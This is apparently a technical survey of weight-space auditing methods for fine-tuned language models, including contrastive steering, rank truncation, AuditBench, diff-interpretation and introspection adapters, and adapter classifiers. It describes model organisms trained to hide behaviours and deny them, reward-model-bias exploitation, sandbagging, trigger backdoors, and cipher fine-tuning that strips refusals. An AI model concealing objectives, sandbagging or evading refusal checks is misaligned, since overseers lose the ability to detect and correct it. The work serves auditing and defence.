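Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) in *Reasoning Vectors* subtracted the weights of a supervised model from those of a model trained with rewards for mathematical reasoning. Adding the difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45.1 to 47.7 per cent, or to 50.0 per cent with an instruction to think step by step. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to 33.4 per cent. Zbeeb and colleagues call these effects symmetric, but the 11.7-point loss was over four times the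 2.6-point gain achieved without the instruction. Damage to the model could explain part of the loss, and testing this would require a comparison with the effect of a random vector of the same size. Each result comes from a single run.

It is also unclear what this vector contains. Zbeeb and colleagues describe the two models as separate fine-tunes of the same starting model, but elsewhere describe the reward-trained one as "further trained". If they were separate, then

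θ_reward − θ_supervised = τ_reward − τ_supervised.

If reward training did not begin from the supervised checkpoint, adding the vector would also subtract the supervised change, and either change could explain the improvement. Starting from that checkpoint would leave only the reward stage's change in the vector. Even if adding this vector improved reasoning, that would show only that reward training installed a transferable skill, not whether the model steers towards correct answers as a target.

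### Contrasting two fine-tunes

A fine-tune meant to install flattery will also teach the model other features of its training answers, such as their length and format. Contrastive weight steering tries to remove these shared changes by training two models from the same starting point. One learns from answers that display a trait, giving weights θ₊, and the other learns from answers that display its opposite, giving θ₋. The direction for the trait is

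w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Suppose both runs make the same shared change s, while the trait adds d in one run and −d in the other. Then

w = (θ₀ + s + d) − (θ₀ + s − d) = 2d.

If the shared change is s = (5, 1) and the trait is d = (0, 1), the two weight changes are s + d = (5, 2) and s − d = (5, 0). The first points mostly along the shared change, but their difference, 2d = (0, 2), contains only the trait. In real runs the shared change cancels less exactly, because each run has its own noise and learning the opposite of a trait need not require the opposite weight change.

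In the 2025 work that introduced the method, researchers instructed a model to show a trait or its opposite and collected its answers to simple questions. They then removed the instructions and trained low-rank adapters on the answers, so that the weights themselves had to produce the trait. They compared the result with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations as it runs.

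On questions unlike the training data, weight steering changed sycophancy more effectively than activation steering, especially in the content of answers rather than just their tone. Another test used models fine-tuned on a mathematics task in which the user always suggested the correct answer, then tested them with users who were always wrong. Weight steering again reduced the tendency to agree more than activation steering did. It was also more effective at making models choose unethical options in multiple-choice questions. When the models reasoned before answering, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

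The evidence covers only one method of activation steering and fairly simple tests. The checks for side effects also relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which could miss damage to longer answers.

The same direction can be used to monitor other fine-tunes. If τ is the weight difference from a new training run, its similarity to w is

cos(τ, w) = (τ·w) / (‖τ‖‖w‖).

High similarity to a trait's direction suggests that the run moved the weights towards that trait, and computing it doesn't require any output from the model. The researchers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations. With a few exceptions, similarity to an "evil" direction distinguished the runs that used such data from control runs.

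This approach could warn developers before anyone finds a prompt that reveals the problem. But an analyst must already suspect a particular trait to build w, and cannot tell from one similarity score when or why a model would behave badly. The researchers also warn that it could miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning during use rather than from a persona strengthened by training.

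### AuditBench

To test whether a weight-editing method can reveal an unknown behaviour, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours the scorers already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such model organisms for *AuditBench* by training each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising Anthropic researchers' work while responding normally to everyone else. Most of the published results use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

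Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, a method called transcript distillation. The rest learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional AI model with the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, half with supervised training on answers edited to remove confessions and half with KTO, a form of preference training that also penalises the original confessions.

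Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before this second stage, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and those trained on transcripts on about 9 per cent. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent.

An investigator agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and proposed ten possible hidden behaviours. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten matched the real one. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The most successful tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0 per cent. For models trained on documents, the rate was 86.6 per cent when supervised training had been used to stop them confessing and 82.6 per cent when KTO had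 been used.

These figures are a demanding standard for any method that uses weights, because the text-completion tool doesn't need access to the weights. The benchmark also tests how well methods find installed behaviours more than how well they find targets. A model that praises Anthropic researchers might be pursuing some further outcome, but its training doesn't require it to.

### Rank truncation

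Rank truncation removes most of a weight difference and keeps only its leading part. The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's matrices from the suspect's and apply singular value decomposition to each difference.
2. Keep only the strongest component of each matrix, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and add it to the base model at its original strength.
3. Ask the resulting model 15 general questions that invite it to admit any unusual traits.
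4. Give its answers to an investigator, in this case GPT-5, which proposes ten hidden behaviours. A separate model judges whether one is correct.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that this succeeded 85 to 98 per cent of the time on AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents, much better than earlier methods, but 18 to 38 per cent of the time on those trained on transcripts, which is near the baseline. These rates are averages over nine repetitions.

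In one example, the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked what quirk it might have, the untruncated model gave a general answer about hedging on uncertain topics. The truncated model suggested that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, and recommended testing this by claiming to be an AI researcher. This answer gave the investigator a specific idea to pursue, although it did not name Anthropic.

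The comparison with AuditBench's own tools is not exact. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, so some of the improvement could come from using GPT-5 instead. The illustrations of the rank-truncation results also use adapters from a smaller version of the benchmark, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. A direct test would be to ask the untruncated models the same 15 questions and give their answers to the same investigator. Running the procedure on the unmodified base model would also show how often ten guesses include a given behaviour by chance.

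The method did well on open habits, such as deferring to users or encouraging emotional attachment, but badly on behaviours that appear only in particular situations, such as inserting flaws when writing a reward function. Auditors would most need weight-space methods for these situational behaviours, because they are often harder to find through ordinary conversation too.

### Testing the explanation for truncation

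The developers suggest that the strongest component of each matrix contains the hidden behaviour, while the weaker ones contain the training not to confess. Truncation would then remove the concealment and leave the behaviour. They call this explanation unverified and acknowledge that training need not, in theory, separate the two neatly.

The way Sheshadri and colleagues built the models makes the idea plausible. They trained one adapter to install the behaviour, froze it, trained another to prevent confession, and added the two together. Each merged difference is therefore

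ΔW = M + N,

where M comes from the behaviour adapter and N from the concealment adapter. If M = 5u₁v₁ᵀ and N = 3u₂v₂ᵀ, with all the input and output directions at right angles, truncation keeps M and removes N, as the explanation predicts. If N had strength 6 instead, truncation would keep the concealment and remove the behaviour.

The two changes could also share an input direction, since both may respond to questions about the model's own character. If M = 5u₁vᵀ and N = 3u₂vᵀ, their sum is

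(5u₁ + 3u₂)vᵀ,

which is already a single component, of strength 5.83. Truncation would then remove nothing. The concealment training also included conversations that demonstrated the hidden behaviour, so N probably strengthened the behaviour as well as suppressing confessions.

The method may have worked better on models trained on documents partly because they were trained for longer. Their behaviour adapters had about 5,000 training steps, from one pass over 40,000 documents with a batch size of eight. The transcript models had about 750 steps, from 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary. The longer training may have made M much larger than N in the document models, so that the leading component came mostly from the behaviour. In the transcript models, M and N may have been closer in size.

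The shape of the adapters is consistent with this account. In the document models, most merged matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the leading component contained at least half of the change's squared Frobenius norm. Stable ranks tended to be higher in the transcript models.

However, a simpler explanation could be that document training teaches a model to describe its behaviour, whereas transcript training mainly teaches it to perform that behaviour. Rank truncation relies on asking the model to describe its behaviour. Transcript models confessed only 9 per cent of the time before concealment training, so they would probably still rarely describe their behaviour even if truncation removed all the concealment. Their poor results may therefore be weak evidence about where the behaviour lies in the weights.

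*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token scores and those of a reference model. This brings out words that the fine-tuned model would normally be too unlikely to produce. Adversarial decoding performs as well as rank truncation without separating the weights. The success of both methods suggests that the concealment was shallow, but not that the first singular component contains the behaviour.

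Studies of adapters in general offer mixed support for keeping only the strongest directions. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that the useful effects of adapters often come from a few singular directions, while many others are neutral or harmful. This supports removing some directions, but the paper's method uses gradients to decide how to reweight them, rather than just keeping the strongest. *LoRA-Lens* warns against assuming that weaker directions are redundant. In the models it examines, training concentrated the adapters for the attention value matrices into fewer directions than the adapters for the query matrices. Yet one factor of the value adapters was about 30 to 350 times more sensitive to small changes than the same factor of the query adapters.

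Anyone with the two AuditBench adapters could test the explanation directly. If u₁ and v₁ are now the leading directions of the merged matrix, its largest singular value splits exactly into two contributions:

σ₁ = u₁ᵀMv₁ + u₁ᵀNv₁.

If σ₁ is 5.0 and the behaviour adapter contributes 4.8, the leading component comes almost entirely from that adapter. If each adapter contributes 2.5, the leading component does not separate them as proposed. A behavioural test could remove only the leading component, and the model would lose most of its hidden behaviour if the explanation is right. Another control would shrink the full difference to the size of the truncated one, since a uniformly weaker change might also weaken the concealment enough for the model to confess.

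### A model trained to please reward models

Anthropic's model, which had learned about 52 invented reward-model biases, is a closer test of whether these methods can find a hidden objective. Anthropic tested it on the five biases held back from its training and on new ones introduced only afterwards. Training can't have given the model a habit of exploiting a particular bias before it learned that the bias existed, so a model that exploits a new one must combine the new information with something more general, such as a tendency to do whatever reward models favour. Anthropic concludes that its model has this tendency.

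The model initially admitted that it wanted high scores. Anthropic therefore trained it to hide its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. This differs from AuditBench, where a separate adapter supplied the concealment. Because this model's objective gives it a reason to conceal that objective, there is less reason to expect the objective and the concealment to occupy separate singular components.

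Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three correctly attributed its behaviour to reward-model biases, and the decisive step was finding the relevant training documents. The fourth team failed and was the only one without access to the training data. A method that could find the objective from the weights would therefore be most useful to an outside auditor who lacks the data.

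In a preliminary test, rank truncation's developers applied it to an adapter trained in this way. They kept one, two or three components per matrix and asked the resulting models for unusual traits, as before. The investigator had only ten guesses, so it could name at most ten of the 52 biases.

| Components kept | Biases correctly named | Investigator blamed reward models | Mentions of "reward model" in the answers |
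|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 |

The failure with one component shows that a general objective may not lie in the strongest direction. The adapter's matrices had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, and the developers suggest that its many biases were spread over more components. With two components, the investigator found some of the habits but not their cause. With three, it found no additional habits but suggested that the model was responding to reward models.

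The result at three components is encouraging, but it rests on only three mentions of reward models in a very small experiment. As with a token readout, the answers could reflect what the model had read about reward models rather than a tendency to pursue high scores. The five biases Anthropic held back could help tell these apart. If the truncated model still exploited them in ordinary tasks, its leading components would contain more than a description of the objective.

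## Training a model to describe or classify weight changes

Rank truncation works only if the truncated model happens to describe its hidden behaviour when asked. Researchers can also use training to find the behaviour. They make many weight changes with known effects and use them as labelled examples. Some train the changed models to describe themselves, while others train a separate classifier on the weight changes.

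### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, set the following task: given a model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how the two differ, produce the answer. The reverse task is much easier. An engineer can choose the answer first, say "Harry Potter", and then fine-tune the model to keep mentioning Harry Potter. Diff Interpretation Tuning, or DIT, uses this to generate its training data:

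1. Fine-tune a base model M in many ways to get models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a known description yᵢ.
2. Attach the same new low-rank adapter, A, to every one of these models and freeze all the other weights.
3. Ask each model the same question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust A to make the correct description more probable.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a fine-tune that was not in the training set, and ask the question.

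Step 3 minimises the average of

−log p(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ with A attached).

Every model gets the same question and adapter, so any difference between two models' answers must come from their weight changes.

In the first evaluation, each of 4,760 rank-1 adapters made a model refer to one topic, such as the NBA, whenever a message began with a secret code ("Your SEP code is 432…"). The training also kept the model close to its original behaviour when the code was wrong or missing. Goel and colleagues trained DIT on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored each guess at the topic from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). In the baselines, a second language model guessed the topic from the adapted model's answers.

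| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Ask for the topic, with the trigger | 3.28 | 4.09 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions, with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without the trigger | 4.76 | 4.82 |

DIT without the trigger did about as well as ordinary questioning with the trigger. Goel and colleagues also tested an agent that could ask both the base model and the suspect model up to 20 questions of its own. The agent did worse than the fixed list of questions, and raising its limit to 100 on Qwen3-4B hardly helped.

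The method needs many examples. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 1.60 with 18 training models, 3.24 with 72 and 4.49 with 582. But by Goel and colleagues' figures, each small example cost under two US cents of computing, and the full training set cost about 75 dollars.

In the second evaluation, DIT had to produce a one-sentence headline instead of a topic. Each of 8,860 adapters was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event, none of which contained the headline. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Prompting the fine-tuned model to write a news story and summarising the result scored 3.65 and 4.11, so DIT's advantage was smaller than in the first evaluation. These models produced their stories on request, whereas those in the first evaluation revealed their topics only after a trigger.

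Although the first evaluation used only rank-1 changes, DIT's scores stayed between 4.54 and 4.88 on adapters of rank 2 to 64. On full fine-tunes, it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B. Asking the Qwen models 20 questions with the trigger still scored 4.53, which shows that they had learned their topics, but a single direct question with the trigger revealed much less than before. DIT also scored 4.58 with a new kind of trigger, an invisible character placed anywhere in the message.

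The method failed when the kind of content changed. The adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the one trained on news scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than asking the question with no adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the secret code instead of the topic, but it found none of the 100 codes in any of five models.

They suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding a behaviour, though they call this partly speculative. For example, a program might answer "yes" only to a password whose scrambled form matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can say "yes", but working out the password is much harder. Khilar's results show that triggers are not always so well hidden, though that method could not have returned a code made only of digits.

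### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the same idea to larger models and more varied behaviours. Their training collection contains 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some follow a crude rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Others add spelling mistakes when asked to correct spelling, and others answer certain questions properly only if the user supplies a password. To remove easy clues, Shenoy and colleagues deleted explicit mentions of the behaviour from many training answers and added examples with false triggers.

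The adapter is trained in two stages. In the first, it is attached to 90 per cent of the models and trained on correct first-person descriptions, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". In the second, it is attached to the remaining models, and a language model scores the accuracy of the resulting descriptions from 1 to 10. Preference training then raises the probability of descriptions that score at least 7 relative to those that score at least two points lower. Some preference pairs contrast the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour. The second stage is meant to reduce reports of invented behaviours, and it improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

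Held-out behaviours from the training categories were fairly easy to recover, especially in larger models. With the first stage alone, the adapter produced correct descriptions 37.7 per cent of the time on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3 per cent on one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate was below 10 per cent at every size.

Performance was much lower on AuditBench, whose models come from a different training process and were trained not to confess. Shenoy and colleagues varied the number of training categories on the 14-billion-parameter model. Increasing the number from one to seven raised the success rate on held-out behaviours from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9 per cent with one category to 10.0 per cent with five, then stopped improving. Part of this gap is probably due to the training against confession rather than the models'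 unfamiliarity.

The main AuditBench test used Llama 3.3 70B and gave the adapter to an investigator agent as a tool. With it, the agent named the hidden behaviour among its ten guesses in 59 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best earlier tool with access to the model's internals. The lead over prompting is small, and the best text-based tool had done almost as well as the adapter in Sheshadri and colleagues' own run of the benchmark. The adapter did, though, produce a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

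The adapter also helped with models that respond to harmful requests only when the requests are written in a cipher, and reply in the same cipher. An attacker can train such a model through a company's fine-tuning service without submitting any readable harmful text. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models, each using a different cipher, and had another language model reduce the adapter's answers to five guesses. The guesses included the loss of refusals in 57.8 per cent of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but the adapter's answers never mentioned a cipher.

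The most direct evidence about targets comes from a copy of Anthropic's model with the 52 reward-model biases. Its answers to 100 general questions disclosed 2 of the biases without the adapter and 16 with it, including one it had not been trained to exploit. But none of the answers said that the model was aiming for high scores from reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work out what the biases had in common. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter on models labelled with one behaviour each, so its training data included no example in which the correct answer was the reason for many behaviours.

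### Reading weights by running them

DIT and introspection adapters both run the changed model, so they have access to its weight change only through activations. If a matrix W has been changed by ΔW and the new adapter adds BA, its output for an activation a is

(W + ΔW + BA)a = Wa + ΔW·a + BAa.

Because the adapter never takes the numbers in ΔW as input, they affect the answer only through ΔW·a, which can be zero when the trigger is absent.

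DIT can still work without the trigger because the adapter changes the activations too. In the earlier example of a dormant change, ΔW = 3uvᵀ with v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, −3) is at right angles to v, so the change adds nothing. If the adapter adds 2v = (1.2, 1.6) at an earlier layer, the activation becomes (5.2, −1.4). Then v·a = 3.12 − 1.12 = 2, so the change adds 6u, as it would with the trigger. The adapter has partly switched on the hidden behaviour, and later layers can turn the result into a description. This fits Goel and colleagues' suggestion that a model need only trigger a variant of the behaviour to report it. Nobody has shown that DIT works this way, and one adapter would have to do it for thousands of models with different triggers. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their method mainly interprets weights or activations.

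Shenoy and colleagues have some evidence that activations contain most of the information needed for a correct description. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they replaced the full adapter with a single fixed vector added to the activations at one layer, and the model still gave correct descriptions 2.4 times as often as it did with no adapter. A rank-1 adapter at one layer reached 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance. They conclude that the training mostly draws out information the model could already nearly express.

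An introspection adapter can also report behaviours that are not part of any weight difference. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models as base models, made fine-tunes of each, and trained adapters on those fine-tunes without labelling the original hidden behaviour. The base models described that behaviour in 8 and 10 per cent of answers with the adapters attached, and never without them. When the behaviour was fine-tuned into an ordinary base model, the rates were 22 and 26 per cent. The adapters therefore respond partly to a model's behaviour, whether or not the training run under study introduced it.

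### Classifiers that see only numbers

A classifier that takes the weight difference as input doesn't have to run the model, which removes the problem of dormant behaviours. However, the classifier has to learn what the weight changes mean without using the network to interpret them.

Han and colleagues trained W2T, a small transformer, on the standard form of each adapter's update. The table gives W2T's AUC for recovering attributes of the training data. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adapter with an attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. GLNet, an earlier network, also accounts for the fact that one update can be factorised in many ways.

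| Each adapter's training data | Adapters | Attributes to recover | Best network on raw factors | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 facial features | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One photograph of a bird | 11,788 | 312 bird features | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| One short text | 20,000 | 28 emotions | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The first two rows use adapters for an image generator. The third uses a language model, where W2T is only modestly better than guessing. Training on a single short text may leave too little information in the weights to classify, so this result may not apply to longer training.

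W2T was far more accurate at predicting how well an adapter performs. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 language-model adapters on the same science questions under different settings, and W2T predicted their test accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. Because all the adapters were trained on the same questions, W2T may mostly have learned to recognise good and bad settings. They then used W2T, without further training, to find adapters for other tasks by similarity. On a ranking score out of 100, it reached 99 for a harder set of science questions but 25 for school mathematics, where comparing the raw weights scored 33.

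### Paul's 38 adapters

The attributes in Han's tests describe training data. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tried to recover the training objective instead. Paul preregistered the hypotheses and criteria for success before making the adapters. All 38 adapters were for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, and changed only the query and value matrices.

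Ten "healthy" adapters came from supervised training on answers that human raters had preferred. Eight came from preference training with the harmlessness ratings reversed, so that it favoured the more harmful answer, and six from the same procedure with the helpfulness ratings reversed. Paul made another ten without gradient training, by computing differences between activations and writing them directly into the adapters' matrices. Six of these were meant to weaken refusals and four to increase flattery. The remaining four adapters were left over from a pilot study.

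For each changed matrix, Paul recorded the size of the change, its shape (including stable rank), and how closely its output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on these features separated healthy adapters from preference-trained ones with an AUC of 1.00, and it also separated the two reversed objectives perfectly. The direction features mattered most, with coefficients about ten times those of the shape features and thirty times those of the size features.

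The perfect scores come from very few adapters. The test sets had two to five adapters per class, and the comparison between the two reversed objectives used five in total. If these were split three to two, random scores would still rank them perfectly one time in ten. Paul found the same separation without using labels, since the main axis of variation among the preference-trained adapters divided the two objectives exactly. But these runs shared a random seed and, within each objective, differed mainly in length, so the separation could reflect a recognisable mark left by each dataset rather than an encoding of "prefer harm". The comparison with healthy adapters is also weaker because they were trained with a different method.

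The weight features had some connection with behaviour. Adapters trained on reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2 per cent for healthy adapters. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Most of this correlation reflects the gap between healthy and preference-trained adapters, since nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

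When Paul applied a classifier trained on preference-trained adapters to adapters made from activation differences, the AUC was 0.00, meaning the classifier rated every one of these adapters healthier than every preference-trained one. Paul does not report how they ranked against the healthy adapters, which would matter more for monitoring. None of the adapters made from activation differences produced coherent text. One automatic judge classed nearly all their output as unsafe, but a stronger one found no harmful answers among 300. The reversal may therefore reflect a broken way of making adapters, and it is too early to expect the same result between two training methods that both work. Still, it shows that a perfect score on adapters made by one method gives no assurance about adapters made by another.

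Paul also trained classifiers on activations. They identified the objective perfectly at every layer, so in this study the information found in the weights was also present in the activations. Paul then compared the direction each classifier used with the main output directions of the weight change at the same layer. The highest cosine similarity was about 0.098. Paul argues from this that weight monitors and activation monitors use independent signals and are unlikely to miss the same things.

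The low similarity is weak support for that claim. The outputs of query and value matrices belong to a layer's internal units, whose axes differ from those of the hidden states on which Paul trained the activation classifiers, so the cosine would probably be low even if both directions concerned the same behaviour. In a space of about 3,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the largest of several thousand such values would be a few times higher, so 0.098 is not far from chance. A fairer comparison would first map each output direction through the rest of the attention block. A direct test for shared blind spots would count how often both monitors fail on the same adapter.

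### Recognising a dataset or a domain

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested separately whether a classifier can recognise a dataset it has seen before and whether it can recognise the kind of data in a new dataset. Paul's design does not separate these abilities. Rane trained 36 adapters for a 0.8-billion-parameter model on 18 datasets, with two runs per dataset, in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. To test domain recognition, Rane held out both runs of one dataset, trained a classifier on the rest, and used it to predict the domain of the held-out runs. To test dataset recognition, Rane gave the classifier one run of a dataset and tested whether it could identify which dataset the other run came from.

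| Evidence | Correct dataset, seen before | Correct domain, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100% | 41.7% |
| Activations on 200 neutral prompts | 100% | 61.1% |
| Answers to the same prompts | 94.4% | 63.9% |
| Guessing | 5.6% | 20% |

The weights did worst on new datasets, although Rane had predicted that they would be the most informative and the answers the least. The 95 per cent interval for the weights, which allows for similarity between the two runs of each dataset, is 19.4 to 63.9 per cent and includes the score expected from guessing.

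This was only a partial test of what weights contain, because Rane's weight features record sizes and singular values but discard the singular directions, which were the most useful features in Paul's study. The features also depend on the adapter's rank. When Rane trained on adapters of rank 16 and tested on five of rank 64, the weight classifier classified all five as medical. The classifier that used answers labeled each dataset the same way at every rank.

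As the first column shows, a perfect score can mean little. A pilot version of Rane's study scored 100 per cent on domains, but a check with shuffled labels showed that the classifier was only recognising datasets it had already seen. Paul's perfect separation could have the same explanation. Ruling that out would require reversing the harmlessness ratings in a different preference dataset and checking whether the original classifier recognised the result.

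### Familiar and unfamiliar objectives

A method trained on known labels tends to describe new models in terms of those labels. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had built to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0 per cent of the models' answers described the model as sandbagging in some way. But many of these answers described password-locked failures on particular subjects, which came from the adapter's training examples rather than the models under test.

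The adapter also produced such claims in 15.8 per cent of answers from AuditBench models that did not sandbag. A sandbagging model is therefore only about twice as likely as one of the others to produce such a claim in a single answer. Repeating the question makes the rate for one model more precise, but it doesn't show how much the rate varies among models that don't sandbag. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter model to use as a control. They report that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its training set to models that have none of them, especially the unmodified base model.

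The answers can depend on the mix of training examples as well as on the model being examined. When Shenoy and colleagues added 100 models with benign roles to the training set, the average rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench's harmful behaviours fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suggest that so many benign examples made descriptions of harmful behaviour less likely in general.

An auditor can deal with some of this by testing the method before relying on it. The test set should include entire categories of behaviour, datasets and training methods that were left out of the method's training data, as well as clean fine-tunes to measure the false alarm rate. The auditor can then use a description as a lead to check. For example, if the adapter's description is that a model adds errors when correcting spelling, the auditor can give the model some spelling to correct.

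Targets are harder to handle this way because nobody has yet labelled models with their targets. DIT's labels are topics and headlines, the introspection adapters' labels are mostly single behaviours, and Paul's are sets of reversed ratings. Training a network to report targets would require many models whose targets had been confirmed by disturbing the models and watching them return to those targets. It would also require controls with the same habits but no common aim, or the network could learn to recognise only the habits.

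## Working back from weights to a reward

For some simple systems, an analyst can calculate an objective from the weights without labelled examples. For reward-trained language models, a similar formula turns the probabilities of two models into a reward. When the two models' weights differ only slightly, the formula can use that difference directly.

### Calculating a controller's cost

Take the two-weight controller with b = 10 and k = 0.5, in the environment without a leak. If e = x − 20 is the distance from its resting value, the action is u = −ke and the next distance is (1 − k)e. Suppose an engineer judges controllers by a cost at every step of

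qe² + ru²,

where q is the price of being away from 20 and r is the price of effort. Starting from a distance e, the total cost over all future steps is

e²(q + rk²)(1 + (1 − k)² + (1 − k)⁴ + …) = e²(q + rk²)/(2k − k²).

The best gain k makes this total as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to k to zero and simplifying gives

q/r = k²/(1 − k).

For k = 0.5 the ratio is 0.5, so the controller is optimal for the cost e² + 2u². As a check, the total cost from a distance of 1 is 2.00 with a gain of 0.5, compared with 2.06 for a gain of 0.4 and 2.05 for 0.6.

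Ordinary optimal control starts from a cost and finds the best control law. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem, which starts from a control law and finds the costs for which it is best. (The calculation above is an elementary special case, not one of Kalman's examples.)

The calculation can distinguish weight changes that produce the same resting value. Raising b to 12 and lowering k to about 0.417 both moved the resting value to 24. With the raised b, the controller is optimal for a target of 24 and an unchanged ratio of 0.5. With the lowered k, it is optimal for the same target but a ratio of 0.30, meaning a reward that penalizes errors less relative to effort.

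However, the answer depends on several assumptions. Multiplying both penalties by ten gives the same best controller, so only their ratio can be recovered. The environment must also be known. If a tenth of x drains away at each step, the same two weights imply a target of 16.7 and a ratio of 0.8, counting effort as any departure from the constant action that offsets the leak. The answer also assumes that the penalties apply to squares. With fourth powers instead, a gain of 0.5 is optimal for 7e⁴ + 8u⁴.

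Finally, the controller has to be optimal for some cost function of the assumed form. A controller with a gain of 1.5 overshoots at every step but still halves its distance from the resting value, so judged by its behaviour it has a target. However, the formula gives a ratio of −4.5, which no pair of positive coefficients can produce. A system can therefore have a target without reaching it optimally under any cost function of this form.

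### The reward implied by two models

Developers who train a chat model with rewards often penalise it for moving too far from the model they started with. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the same probability after training, the training tries to maximise

average reward − β × (KL divergence of π from π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known solution to this problem. The best possible model is

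π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where r(x,y) is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt. The formula has this shape because moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't improve a model that is already the best possible. The reward gained from the move must therefore equal the extra penalty, which requires r − β log(π/π₀) to have the same value for every answer to a given prompt.

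Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, only C earns a reward, and β = 1.

| Answer | π₀ | Reward | π₀ × exp(reward) | π | log(π/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.372 | −0.295 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.223 | −0.295 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.405 | 0.705 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.344, and dividing by Z gives the trained probabilities. The log ratio for C is exactly 1 higher than for A or B, which is the gap in reward. This calculation needs the starting model because A is still more probable than B in the trained model, even though they have the same reward. Their log ratios are equal because their rewards are equal.

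Rewards of 5, 5 and 6 would have produced the same trained model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds for any two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. An analyst can therefore compare answers to one prompt, but can't tell whether the reward was higher overall for poems than for recipes. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0.1 with β = 0.1 would also have produced the same model. An analyst who doesn't know β can recover only the ratio of reward to penalty, much as only q/r could be recovered from the controller.

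Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to simplify preference training. In the standard model of human comparisons, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. The prompt's term is the same for both answers and cancels in the difference, so a developer can fit the language model's probabilities to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

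An auditor can use the same cancellation to test for a reward that favours chocolate. The auditor could write pairs of recipes that differ only in whether they include chocolate, run both models on each recipe, and compare the log ratios. Higher log ratios for the chocolate versions across many pairs would suggest that training favoured chocolate. Neither model has to generate the recipes, because the log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

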